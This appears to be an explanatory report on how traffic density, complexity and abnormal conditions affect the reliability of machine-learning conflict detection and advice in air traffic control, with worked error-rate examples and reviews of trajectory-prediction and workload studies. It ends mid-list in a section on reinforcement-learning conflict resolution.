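# How Traffic Density, Task Complexity and Abnormal Conditions Affect the Reliability of Machine-Learning Advice in Air Traffic Control

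## How air traffic controllers separate aircraft and what learned advice adds

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in an orderly flow between airports. Each controller, or small team of controllers, works one block of airspace, called a sector, watching its traffic on a radar display and giving pilots instructions by radio. For decades software has warned controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. More recently researchers have turned to machine learning, in which a program works out rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to improve those warnings and suggest how the controller should respond. How full the sector is, how complex its traffic is and whether anything unusual is happening affect both how often this advice is right and how well the controller can tell good advice from bad.

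### One crossing conflict, from first notice to monitoring

The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, away from the busy airspace around airports, it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one of the two is required, so an aircraft may fly directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher. The figures vary with place and equipment. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers (*Section 5. Radar Separation*) require 5 miles en route below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles from there up. They permit 3 miles in designated areas up to about 23,000 feet where the position data are good enough.

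A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum if nobody acts, and an actual breach is called a loss of separation. *Conflict Detection*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives the example of two airliners flying level at the same height on crossing routes. PRE0405 is 100 miles from the crossing point at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour) and will reach it in 15 minutes. REK0365 is 20 miles further out but 60 knots faster, gaining a mile every minute, so it will be 5 miles short of the crossing when PRE0405 gets there.

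That looks like exactly the minimum, but the controller has to act because the gap keeps shrinking while REK0365 approaches the crossing and PRE0405 has barely passed it. If the routes meet at right angles, the aircraft will be closest about 22 seconds later, roughly 3.3 miles apart.

Controllers find potential conflicts by elimination. They scan for aircraft at the same level, discard the pairs that plainly cannot meet, and measure the rest with an on-screen line that shows distance and bearing. SKYbrary describes detecting a conflict as arguably the hardest part of the job, and solving it as fairly straightforward once the controller has seen it.

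SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes the usual remedies. The controller can move one aircraft 1,000 feet up or down for a few minutes and then return it to its cruising level. If the two routes merged instead of crossing, the change would normally have to be 2,000 feet, because the level in between is for traffic going the other way. Slowing REK0365 disturbs the flight least but takes time to work. If the routes cross at right angles and the controller acts 15 minutes ahead, a cut of a little over 10 knots would restore the 5 miles. With only 5 minutes left, it would take nearly 30 knots, before allowing for wind or a slow response. Changing an aircraft's heading, which controllers call vectoring, suits almost any geometry but lengthens the flight. According to SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques*, controllers usually resolve a crossing conflict by turning the aircraft that will reach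 the crossing second, which here is REK0365.

Any remedy has to fit the rest of the traffic. For instance, sending an aircraft on a direct route can solve one conflict but create another, called a secondary conflict.

Once the controller has chosen the turn, they radio the instruction, or clearance, and the pilot repeats it. This readback gives the controller a chance to catch a misheard heading. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* explains that if the controller misses the error, the aircraft may depart from the intended clearance and nobody may notice until the deviation shows on the display. So the controller keeps watching until the two aircraft are safely past each other, and only then sends REK0365 back to its own route. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a further good practice that British trainees learn,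 the fail-safe technique of giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more.

### Alerts, probes and advisories

A short-term conflict alert is a safety net for conflicts that everyone has missed. It projects radar tracks forward and sets off a visual alarm, in some systems with a sound, if any two aircraft have breached the separation minimum or soon will. SKYbrary's *Short Term Conflict Alert (STCA)* gives the usual look-ahead time as two minutes. In the example above, the alarm would come about 13 minutes after the controller could first have measured the problem. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, points out that these alerts have to keep false alarms down without missing real conflicts, and that this takes special adjustment near airports, where minima are smaller and aircraft turn, climb and descend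 more often.

Controllers use a conflict probe to plan much further ahead. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* gives a horizon of up to 20 minutes, enough to catch PRE0405 and REK0365 at the start. Projecting a radar track in a straight line doesn't work that far ahead, so the probe relies on flight plans and the clearances controllers have entered. The accuracy of those entries therefore limits the accuracy of its forecasts. Many systems also have a "what-if" function that lets a controller test a clearance before issuing it.

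Here, a resolution advisory means a manoeuvre that software suggests to the controller. Pilots use the same term for a cockpit collision-avoidance command. The simplest advisories to controllers need no machine learning. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* describes a program that checks pairs of aircraft five to eight minutes ahead, further than the alert but not as far as the probe. Some local versions also propose a remedy, such as a 10-degree right turn for one of the two aircraft. Conventional software can do this by calculating the closest approach for each candidate heading.

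Advice of this kind ranks low on the ten-level scale of automation used in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). At level one, the computer offers no help. At levels two to four, it offers every option, a few, or just one, and the human still chooses and acts. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level six it acts unless the human vetoes in time, and at level ten it acts regardless of the human. The Council, an American scientific advisory body, argued that the more uncertain a task's consequences are, the lower its level of automation should be. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, but the results of a clearance are uncertain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly.

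### Where machine learning can enter

The most modest use of machine learning is to predict trajectories, which every tool above depends on. Climbs are harder to forecast than level flight. SKYbrary warns that a tactical tool working from radar data alone is unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots during the climb or descent. A model trained on thousands of past climbs, with the aircraft type and the wind on the day, can forecast a new climb from those that resemble it. The controller sees the same kind of warning as before, but it is based on a better forecast, or on a worse one if the flight resembles nothing in the records.

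Machine learning can also classify conflicts. Developers train a program on many pairs of aircraft, each labeled "conflict" or "harmless", and the program learns to estimate how likely a new pair is to breach the minimum. Someone must then decide how high that estimate has to be before the tool alerts the controller. Correct labels are hard to obtain because controllers step in before most conflicts become losses of separation. If a recording shows two aircraft 6 miles apart, the pair may have been harmless or a controller may have resolved a conflict, so developers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.

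Other programs imitate controllers. They learn from records of past conflicts, each paired with the controller's solution, and propose what a controller would probably have done. Controllers may be readier to take advice that resembles their own habits, but those habits vary. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, found that controllers in some studies mostly changed headings while those in others preferred to change levels, and that more experienced controllers seemed more consistent. Students are poor substitutes for professionals. In one experiment, students with three hours of training used speed changes, which professionals rarely use, in 19% of cases. The survey also notes that human demonstrations may leave out rare but critical situations, such as recovering from a mistake, a weakness of imitation already familiar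 from self-driving cars.

Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The program controls simulated traffic, receives a score for the results and adjusts its choices to score higher. Formally, the task is a Markov decision process, written (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*):

- *S* is the set of states, here the positions, heights and velocities of the aircraft.
- *A* is the set of actions, such as "turn REK0365 right 10 degrees" or "do nothing".
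- *P* gives the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Wind and slow pilots come in here.
- *R* is the reward, a number for each pairing of state and action.

The program searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest total reward over time. The result therefore depends on the reward *R*, and the survey lists its design as one of the main difficulties. If developers penalise only losses of separation, the best policy may spread aircraft widely across the sector. If they penalise delay too heavily, it may reduce the margins between aircraft. The simulator matters just as much, because the program trains only on situations that the simulator includes.

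### What controllers have in 2026

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues at the British air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute wrote that air traffic control was still a manual task. They said that tools in operation flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. This is slightly too broad, since some tactical tools propose headings, but nothing contradicts their claim that controllers still make the decisions. The closest approach to automated decisions that they knew of was ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol, which was not yet in service and uses heuristics (hand-made rules of thumb) rather than machine learning.

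Since then the FAA has put AI into daily use, though at an earlier stage of the work. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the SMART system as a planning layer that predicts traffic flows and recommends routes and departure times before aircraft leave. The FAA calls this AI without specifying which parts are machine learning. The system began operating around Washington on 21 September 2026, and in November the agency extended it to all 22 en-route centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). FAA specialists review the output and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to local managers. The managers decide whether to adopt them, and controllers remain responsible for separation.

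The FAA has reported early results for 180 rerouted flights, which saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures measure efficiency, not how often the predictions were right. The November announcement also did not include answers to the questions about testing and training that more than two dozen members of Congress had raised a month earlier.

### Density, complexity and abnormal conditions

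Traffic density is the number of aircraft in a given volume of airspace at one time. A sector with 18 aircraft at the morning peak has three times the density of the same sector with six aircraft at noon. Density matters most when something goes wrong, because closely spaced aircraft leave less time to respond and fewer safe manoeuvres, or in the extreme case none. The National Research Council gives the example of a radar failure, which is far more serious in saturated airspace at rush hour than in an empty sky at 3 a.m.

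Task complexity is how hard a traffic situation is to handle, regardless of the number of aircraft. When an airliner is climbing from 14,000 to 36,000 feet, for example, the controller has to check for conflicts at its present level, its final level and every level in between, and judge whether it will finish the climb before it leaves the sector. According to SKYbrary, its ground speed will also change substantially during the climb, so the simple arithmetic that worked for PRE0405 no longer works. If the aircraft were in level flight instead, the density would be the same but the task would be much easier.

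An abnormal condition is an event outside routine operation, such as an emergency, faulty data, a failed tool or a storm that aircraft have to avoid. A storm can make software unreliable even when the software is working correctly. Pilots ask to fly around the cloud, and their paths become hard to predict. Controllers should enter each new path into the system, but this adds work when they are already busy. If they don't, the conflict probe keeps calculating from routes that the aircraft are no longer flying. The storm also raises traffic density, because the diverted aircraft crowd into the remaining clear air.

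### Reliability, trust and workload

Reliability here means the share of cases in which a tool's output is correct, and the figure can't be interpreted without knowing which cases were tested. Suppose a hypothetical advisory tool is right in 98 of 100 conflicts between level aircraft and in 80 of 100 that involve a climb. Its measured reliability could be anywhere from 80% to 98%, depending on the mix of the two types in the test.

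Trustworthiness is whether a tool deserves to be relied on, and trust is the controller's attitude to it. A controller can trust a tool more or less than it deserves, because trust depends on how reliable the tool seems and on factors such as how familiar and understandable it seems. Calibration of trust is how closely a controller's reliance on a tool matches the tool's reliability in the current situation. With the invented tool above, a well-calibrated controller would check its advice on climbing aircraft more closely than its advice on level ones, which would require knowing more than its overall average reliability.

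Poorly calibrated trust can be too low or too high. When some cockpit warning systems were new, they gave so many false alarms that pilots learned to discount them, at the risk of ignoring a real one. Too much trust leads to complacency, which is lax monitoring of a tool that usually works. The National Research Council reviewed experiments on conventional automation and reported that people were worse at detecting failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when they did the task by hand, and that the effect was strongest when they had several tasks at once. As a tool improves and its failures become rarer, the person monitoring it becomes more likely to miss one.

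Complacency also weakens situation awareness, the controller's grasp of where the traffic is now and where it is going. People are better at remembering changes they made themselves than changes made for them. A controller who has been accepting advice for an hour may therefore have a poorer picture of the sector when the advice stops.

The outcome then depends on workload, often defined as the time that tasks require divided by the time available. If a controller has 90 seconds of work to do in the next two minutes, the ratio is 0.75. If the conflict probe fails and manual checking adds another minute, the ratio rises to 1.25, and some tasks have to wait. The ratio rises further if complex traffic makes the checking take longer or dense traffic leaves the controller less time.

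## Why error rates change with density and complexity

For every pair of aircraft it checks, a conflict tool either raises an alert or does not, and the pair is either a real conflict or harmless. That makes four possible results. An alert for a real conflict is a hit, and the absence of one is a miss. An alert for a harmless pair is a false alarm, and the absence of one is a correct rejection. An alert that comes too late for the controller to use counts as a miss. If *H*, *M*, *F* and *C* are the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, then:

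- hit rate = *H* / (*H* + *M*)
- false alarm rate = *F* / (*F* + *C*)
- reliability = (*H* + *C*) / (*H* + *M* + *F* + *C*)
- positive predictive value = *H* / (*H* + *F*)

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) applies these formulas to a conventional American conflict probe. The examples below use two of the paper's figures, a hit rate of 0.91 and a false alarm rate of 0.035. These are illustrative, since no tool keeps the same rates in all traffic.

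A controller looking at an alert wants to know whether the conflict is real. Positive predictive value answers that, and it depends partly on the tool and partly on how common conflicts are. If *p* is the share of encounters that are conflicts, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

positive predictive value = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here is the same tool applied to three sets of 20,000 encounters:

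| Encounters that are conflicts | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Reliability | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91 | 9 | 697 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 182 | 18 | 693 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 2% | 364 | 36 | 686 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

From the first row to the last, the number of hits quadruples, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all the encounters are harmless in every row. The share of alerts that are false therefore falls from seven in eight to about two in three. Even so, reliability stays at 0.96 throughout because correct rejections far outnumber all other outcomes.

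Excluding the correct rejections would lower reliability in the middle row from 0.96 to 0.20. Which figure is fairer depends on what the correct rejections are. A pair that passes 24 miles apart is a correct rejection, but Rein and colleagues point out that controllers would not worry about such a pair. Counting many such pairs lowers the false alarm rate without improving the tool.

### Twice the aircraft, four times the pairs

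A group of *n* aircraft contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 aircraft make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Suppose that 1% of pairs are conflicts at both traffic levels and the tool's two rates stay the same. With 10 aircraft, the tool would raise an average of 2.0 alerts, of which 0.4 would be real. With 20, it would raise an average of 8.3, of which 1.7 would be real. The positive predictive value is 0.21 in both cases.

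On these assumptions, higher density increases the number of alerts but does not make them less reliable. The extra alerts can still be a serious problem. If each one takes 15 seconds to check, total checking time rises from half a minute to about two minutes, while the controller also has twice as many aircraft to look after.

The fourfold increase has good theoretical support. *Analytical Models of Perceived Air Traffic Control Conflicts* derives formulas for crossing and overtaking traffic in which the expected number of conflicts is proportional to the square of the aircraft flow. Jardin (2004) found that a binomial model, which treats each case as independent and equally likely to be a conflict, closely matched the number of conflicts when nobody intervened to resolve them.

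*An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (2016) reports that potential conflicts grew faster than the square of the number of flights, because the extra flights tended to be in the air at the same times. Limits on how many aircraft a sector could accept spread the flights out and reduced the effect. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (2018) used simulation to test several assumptions in formulas built on idealised traffic. It found that some led to substantial underestimates of conflicts, which adjusting the formulas could correct.

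The layout of the routes also matters. *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) models streams of aircraft that merge and cross, and finds that intermediate layouts do better than either forcing traffic into a few streams or scattering it over many. Two sectors with equal traffic can therefore have different values of *p*. An alert from the same tool is then more likely to be correct in the sector with more conflicts, provided that the tool's hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in both sectors, which they often aren't.

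### How error grows with look-ahead time

If an aircraft flies 10 knots faster than forecast, it will be 1.7 nautical miles ahead of its predicted position after 10 minutes. After 20 minutes it will be 3.3 miles ahead, which is two-thirds of the usual minimum horizontal separation.

Wind commonly causes errors of this size. Paielli and Erzberger (1996) explain in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* that a cruising aircraft normally holds a set airspeed, so its groundspeed depends on the wind, which forecasters can only estimate. The error in its predicted position along the track typically grows by about 0.25 nautical miles a minute, equivalent to a 15-knot error in groundspeed, and faster in climbs and descents. The sideways error stays roughly constant, between about half a mile and a mile, because the autopilot keeps steering the aircraft back to its route.

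Their method, which uses no machine learning, turns these errors into a probability of conflict. It treats each aircraft's error as a normal distribution, combines the two, and works out how much of the combined distribution falls inside the zone where the aircraft would be too close. For two aircraft in level flight at the same height, the answer reduces to:

*P* = Φ((*s* − *d*)/σ) − Φ((−*s* − *d*)/σ)

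Here *s* is the separation minimum, *d* is the forecast distance at the closest point, σ is the standard deviation of the combined error measured at right angles to their relative motion, and Φ is the cumulative normal probability. Take two aircraft crossing at right angles at equal speeds, with independent errors, a sideways error of one mile each and an along-track error that grows at the typical rate. The probabilities of conflict are then:

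| Time to the closest point | Forecast to pass 2 miles apart | Forecast to pass 8 miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 13% |
| 20 minutes | 64% | 27% |

A tool that alerts whenever the probability of conflict exceeds 50% would rarely be wrong about either pair five minutes ahead. Twenty minutes ahead, it would alert for every pair like the first, although 36% of them would turn out to be harmless, and it would miss the 27% of pairs like the second that turn out to be conflicts. Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch those conflicts, but 73% of the alerts for pairs like the second would then be false. No threshold would make the tool as accurate at twenty minutes as it is at five.

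Linear growth in the error is a reasonable assumption for aircraft that hold an airspeed, but too pessimistic for those that have to reach a point at a set time. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) describes a model in which the error grows for the first two-thirds of the flight to that point, after which the flight computer adjusts the airspeed to arrive within about 10 seconds, or 1.25 miles at 450 knots. Qian and Mao (2014), in *A Complexity Indicator for 4D Flight Trajectories Based on Conflict Probability*, treat the error as constant, on the grounds that satellite navigation and modern flight management computers have made it nearly so. Their case is weaker because they don't measure this, and better navigation shows where an aircraft is now but doesn't by itself predict the wind it will meet.

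### Climbs, turns and unknown intentions

Predicting height is rarely a problem when both aircraft are level. Paielli and Erzberger put the typical vertical error at about 100 feet. In a climb, however, a timing error causes a height error. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute that is 30 seconds behind its forecast is 1,000 feet too low, an error equal to the vertical separation minimum.

Climbs are hard to time because the software on the ground does not have the aircraft's mass or the speeds the crew has selected. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) measured the resulting errors in 29 days of British radar data from September 2019. A standard physics model that made one forecast at the start and never updated it had an average error of 96 seconds for the time to the top of a climb and 112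 seconds for the time to the bottom of a descent.

The paper's own method first fits a small set of equations to each recorded climb by the same aircraft type. When a new climb begins, it selects up to 400 of these fitted climbs as candidates. Every six seconds, when the radar updates, it gives more weight to the candidates that best predicted the latest height and speed. The forecast for a heavily loaded aircraft, which climbs slowly, is therefore soon based on other slow climbs. The average error fell to about 5 seconds for climbs and 7 for descents.

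Those averages include forecasts made shortly before the aircraft levelled off, which are easy. A fairer comparison is with a simple filter that also updates at every radar return but assumes that the aircraft will keep its current speed and rate of climb. The filter's errors were about 10 seconds in climbs and 19 seconds in descents, so the learned method still cut the error by roughly half in climbs and by more than that in descents. In *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026), adding 14 measures of weather and operating context also improved learned forecasts of climbs by 20%, averaged over ten aircraft types.

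Turns cause a different sort of error. If an aircraft flying at 450 knots makes a 90-degree turn one minute later than expected, its new track will be 7.5 miles from the forecast one. Its past movement may not show when or whether it will turn. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight arriving at San Francisco, which may turn left or continue straight depending on its runway and its place in the queue, neither of which appears in position data.

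Their program deals with this by generating many possible futures for each aircraft instead of one. They trained it on 1.15 million short stretches of track, recorded around San Francisco over 12 days in April 2026, to predict about two minutes ahead. That is the horizon of a short-term conflict alert rather than a conflict probe. When they counted only the generated path, out of 20, that came closest to the real one, the program's average error was 31% to 41% lower than that of an older method that also generates several futures. This measure favours programs that guess widely because it ignores the other 19 paths, whereas a conflict tool needs the right probability for each possible manoeuvre. Petit and colleagues therefore also scored the whole spread of guesses, and report that the probabilities were close to correct where routes divide.

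The obvious remedy is to give the program the missing information about what the pilot intends to do. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) tested this at airfields with no control tower, using the plans that pilots announce by radio. Learned forecasts still lost accuracy at longer horizons, but they lost less when the program had the radio calls. In a controlled sector, the missing information is often a clearance that the controller has given but not yet entered into the system.

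### Room to manoeuvre and secondary conflicts

An alert concerns one pair of aircraft, but a resolution advisory has to be safe with respect to every aircraft nearby. The advisory's reliability can therefore fall as density rises, even if the software gets no worse at judging pairs. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time when it predicts that a proposed turn will keep clear of one neighbouring aircraft. If the errors are independent, it will be right about all the neighbours 95% of the time when there are five and 82% when there are 20.

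In the crossing conflict described earlier, dense traffic could also limit the controller's options. A third aircraft flying parallel to REK0365 might rule out the turn behind PRE0405, and a fourth aircraft 1,000 feet above might rule out the climb. That would leave a speed change, which works only if the controller instructs it early.

According to Paielli and Erzberger, an early manoeuvre is gentle and adds little distance but may be wrong or unnecessary, while a late one is more certain but harsher. A harsh manoeuvre takes up more airspace, so where airspace is scarce, the controller and the software have to act sooner, using less accurate forecasts.

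Secondary conflicts can multiply. If each manoeuvre creates *k* of them on average, and each of those needs one manoeuvre, then the number of manoeuvres for every original conflict is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

Diverting an aircraft to resolve one conflict can create others. If each resolution creates *k* new conflicts on average, one initial conflict leads to a total of about 1.1 conflicts when *k* is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.5, and 5 when it is 0.8. The value of *k* rises with density because a diverted aircraft passes more neighbours, so a modest increase in traffic can cause a large increase in work. When *k* is 1 or more, the chain of conflicts has no natural end.

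Dense traffic does not always cascade like this. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (Hand, Mao and Feron, 2010) examines endless streams of aircraft that cross one another, with each aircraft resolving its conflicts in turn. It proves that the deviations stay within fixed bounds for every arrangement it considers. However, traffic near a busy airport may be less orderly than these streams. *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2017) analyses records from the airspace around Guangzhou. It reports that potential conflicts and controllers' radio calls became chaotic, in the mathematical sense that small differences grow into large ones, when traffic was congested or close to it. If that is right, forecasts there should go wrong sooner when controllers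 have the least room to correct them.

### Why an aircraft count does not measure complexity

*Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from the same day in August 2019 in a sector above London. At about 10:40, the controllers were talking to four aircraft, and over the next 10 minutes they issued five clearances to the aircraft on their display. Just after noon, they were talking to seven, with two more about to enter, and issued 26 clearances. The number of aircraft had about doubled, while the number of clearances was about five times as high. The paper notes that several aircraft in the second case were climbing or descending across the middle of the sector.

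The number of aircraft is still a useful measure. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviews decades of research that treats it as the most important single influence on workload. But the paper also cites findings that a small number of aircraft can overload a controller if they interact in a complicated way. Researchers have tried several ways of measuring the other influences on workload.

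The best-known is dynamic density, which adds up features of the traffic, each multiplied by a weight:

*D* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The features *x* might be the number of aircraft, the number climbing or descending, the mix of aircraft types and the number of potential conflicts. Researchers choose the weights *w* to make the total match controllers' workload as closely as possible. NATS uses a score of this form in its Traffic Load Prediction Device, with separate weights for each sector and extra points for flights on routes that local experts consider troublesome.

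The sum is simple to calculate, but its weights are hard to interpret because traffic with more varied speeds and headings also has more conflicts, and the regression cannot easily separate their effects. Pang and colleagues add that controllers change their methods when they get busy, so workload may not rise linearly with any feature. *Aircraft Proximity Maps Based on Data-Driven Flow Modeling* (2011) notes that dynamic density is calculated from the positions of aircraft at one instant, so forecasting it requires an accurate prediction of the traffic. A forecast of complexity 20 minutes ahead is therefore subject to all the errors described above, and is probably least accurate in the complex traffic it is meant to detect.

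Solution-space measures rate complexity by the share of an aircraft's possible headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. If an aircraft can turn up to 30 degrees either way in 5-degree steps, it has 13 possible headings, counting its present one. If neighbouring traffic blocks four, the score is 4/13, or 31%, and if it blocks 11, the score is 85%. Two sectors with the same number of aircraft can have very different scores, and a good resolution advisory is harder to find when the score is higher. The measure usually considers one aircraft at a time, so it can miss solutions in which the controller frees a blocked aircraft by moving another.

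Graph measures treat each aircraft as a point and draw a line between any two that are close. *From Single Aircraft to Communities* (Isufaj, Omeri and colleagues, 2022) gives each line a weight that rises from 0 at a chosen distance to 1 at the separation minimum. An aircraft's "strength" is the sum of the weights of its lines. In one example, five aircraft have strengths of 1.1, 1.4, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.1. An aircraft count treats all five alike, but the last contributes only 2% of the total strength. Strength helps show which aircraft are causing the trouble, which is a real advantage over dynamic density, and Isufaj and colleagues criticise dynamic density for not showing this. However, the weights depend only on distance, so at a given distance two aircraft flying away from each other score the same as two flying towards each other. In the quiet London case at 10:40, the graph measures were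 high.

### A graph neural network model of controller task demand

Henderson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate complexity from what controllers did next. Their model takes a snapshot of the traffic and predicts how many clearances to change heading, level or speed the controller will issue to those aircraft over the next 10 minutes. They built the model for research rather than operational use, and it does not advise the controller.

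The data came from July to September 2019 in one sector above London, where most aircraft are climbing or descending, and included more than 116,000 clearances. The researchers took a snapshot every three minutes during the day, about 21,000 in all, and kept back one week in August for testing.

In each snapshot, every aircraft is a point with its position, level, speed, direction and rate of climb, and facts such as how far it is from the level at which it must leave the sector. A line joins two aircraft if the ranges of heights they may occupy overlap, allowing a 1,000-foot buffer. For example, an aircraft climbing from 22,000 to 30,000 feet gets a line to one cruising at 26,000, however far apart they are on the map. Each line records the distance between the two aircraft and their closing speed. The neural network passes information along the lines, learning how much weight to give each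 neighbour, and predicts the clearances for each aircraft and for the whole sector.

The simplest baseline was a rule, based on interviews with controllers, that counts one clearance for every aircraft that has neither reached its exit level nor been cleared to it. The other two were random forest and XGBoost, standard machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. They used each aircraft's own features but no information about its neighbours.

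| Method | Average error, in clearances per 10 minutes | Typical error when controllers issued 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on exit levels | 3.44 | not given |
| Random forest | 1.87 | 3.9 too few |
| XGBoost | 1.86 | 3.6 too few |
| Graph neural network | 1.83 | 2.0 too few |

All three learned models were far better than the rule, but the graph network was only slightly better overall than the other two. This weakens the case that modelling the interactions between aircraft is what improves performance. The network got much worse when the researchers removed or scrambled its lines, but this shows only that the network depends on them, since methods without lines did almost as well.

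The network's main advantage over the tree methods was in the busiest tenth of snapshots, where it underestimated by much less. The researchers attribute this to having shown the network busy snapshots, which were rare, more often than they occurred in the data. It still typically predicted two clearances too few in the busiest snapshots, and it was slightly worse than the tree methods in moderately busy ones.

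The number of clearances is not the same as difficulty, since a skilful controller may untangle a complicated situation with two or three. The researchers therefore added a second step. They remove one aircraft from the snapshot, run the network again and see how far the predicted total falls:

φᵢ = *C*(*G*) − *C*(*G* without aircraft *i*)

*G* is the snapshot and *C* is the predicted number of clearances. An aircraft that needs no instructions but forces the controller to move three others gets a high score. The sector's task demand is the sum of these scores.

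This total had a correlation of 0.91 with the clearances that controllers issued and 0.74 with the number of aircraft. The NATS complexity score had a correlation of 0.76 with clearances and 0.94 with the number of aircraft, so it mostly follows the aircraft count. At about 12:25 on the same day, the NATS score was average while the network's task demand peaked, and controllers then issued 18 clearances in 10 minutes. The comparison favours the network, though, because its developers trained it to predict clearances and the NATS score had a different purpose. The result shows that the network predicts activity well, but it doesn't show that the network measures workload, because nobody asked the controllers how hard they were working.

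Pang and colleagues asked retired controllers to handle simulated arrivals at Phoenix and rate their own workload from 1 to 7. The 25-minute scenarios included heavy traffic with and without events such as a change of runway. Graph networks predicted the ratings better than hand-made complexity measures did, and the distances between aircraft added useful information beyond the number of aircraft. This is more direct evidence that complexity involves more than density, although it comes from a few procedures at a single airport. A good complexity score could help managers divide flights between controllers or between people and software.

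### Distribution shift

A machine-learning model is most accurate in situations like those common in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the model is used. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, so when nearly all of them are routine, a model can do badly on the rest and still have a low average error.

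Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones. If 1% of the test cases are unusual, its overall error rate is 2.4%. If a line of storms makes half the cases unusual for an hour, the error rate in that hour is 21%.

In the British study of climbs and descents, the method that learned from past flights was more accurate than the simple filter for an aircraft type with many training examples, but slightly less accurate for a type with few. Pepper and colleagues had nearly 17,000 climbs by the Boeing 737-800 to train on, and their method's average error for that type was 5.6 seconds, against 9.9 for the filter. They had only 61 climbs by the Boeing 787-10, for which their method's error was 6.3 seconds and the filter's was 5.6.

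Rarity explains only part of the difference. The learned method also did worse than the filter on the Pilatus PC-12, a small propeller aircraft, but it did better on the Falcon 2000, a business aircraft about as rare in the data. The researchers suggest that propeller aircraft often descend at a fixed rate, as the simple filter assumes. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* likewise found that deep ensembles were the best learning method for common aircraft, while Gaussian processes were generally better for infrequent ones. If a developer chose a single method by its average score, the choice would mostly reflect performance on common types.

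The data can also shift when the place or date changes. Petit and colleagues gave their program each aircraft's absolute position, which let it learn the published routes around San Francisco without a chart. Because it learned those specific routes, it would need retraining for another city, and possibly for San Francisco after a change of procedures. The London task-demand model likewise uses data from one sector in one summer, and Henderson and colleagues leave its performance elsewhere to future work.

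Dense and complex traffic is a source of distribution shift because the busiest situations are the rarest in the records. A model therefore has the fewest training examples of the situations that leave the least room to recover from a mistake. Training it on the busy examples more often helps, as it did in London, but doesn't add situations that never occurred. Controllers also work to prevent the worst situations, and the records may not include any emergencies or radar failures.

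Some methods estimate the uncertainty of a model's predictions. Pang and colleagues used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, such as a workload of "4 or 5", instead of a single answer. The developer uses cases kept back from training to set the size of the sets so that they contain the right answer in, for example, 90% of cases. That rate is guaranteed only if new cases come from the same mix as the ones kept back. Sets calibrated on ordinary afternoons can therefore be too narrow during a storm, while the controller would still see the same stated confidence.

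## Simulation tests of learned conflict resolution in sparse and dense traffic

Records of real traffic contain few very busy periods, but a simulator can produce as many as a developer wants. Programs based on reinforcement learning train in simulators, and researchers usually test them there too, with no controller involved. Five studies published between 2019 and 2026 tested such programs, and one also ran a conventional method for comparison. Where the studies varied the traffic, failures generally increased with the number of aircraft, including for programs that had trained in dense traffic.

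### How a program learns to resolve conflicts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, trained a program to fly one airliner across a square of airspace about 400 km (216 nautical miles) wide, with three flight levels 300 metres apart. The airliner starts at a random point on the edge and has to reach a random point inside. Other aircraft, which the researchers call intruders, cross the square on fixed routes. The program learns by repeating four steps:

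1. It receives the position, speed, heading and level of its own aircraft, the same kind of information about the three nearest intruders, and the relative position of its destination.
2. It chooses one of 27 actions. Each combines a heading change (5 degrees left, 5 degrees right or none), a speed change (50 knots faster, 50 knots slower or none) and a level change (one up, one down or none).
3. The simulator moves every aircraft forward and calculates the reward.
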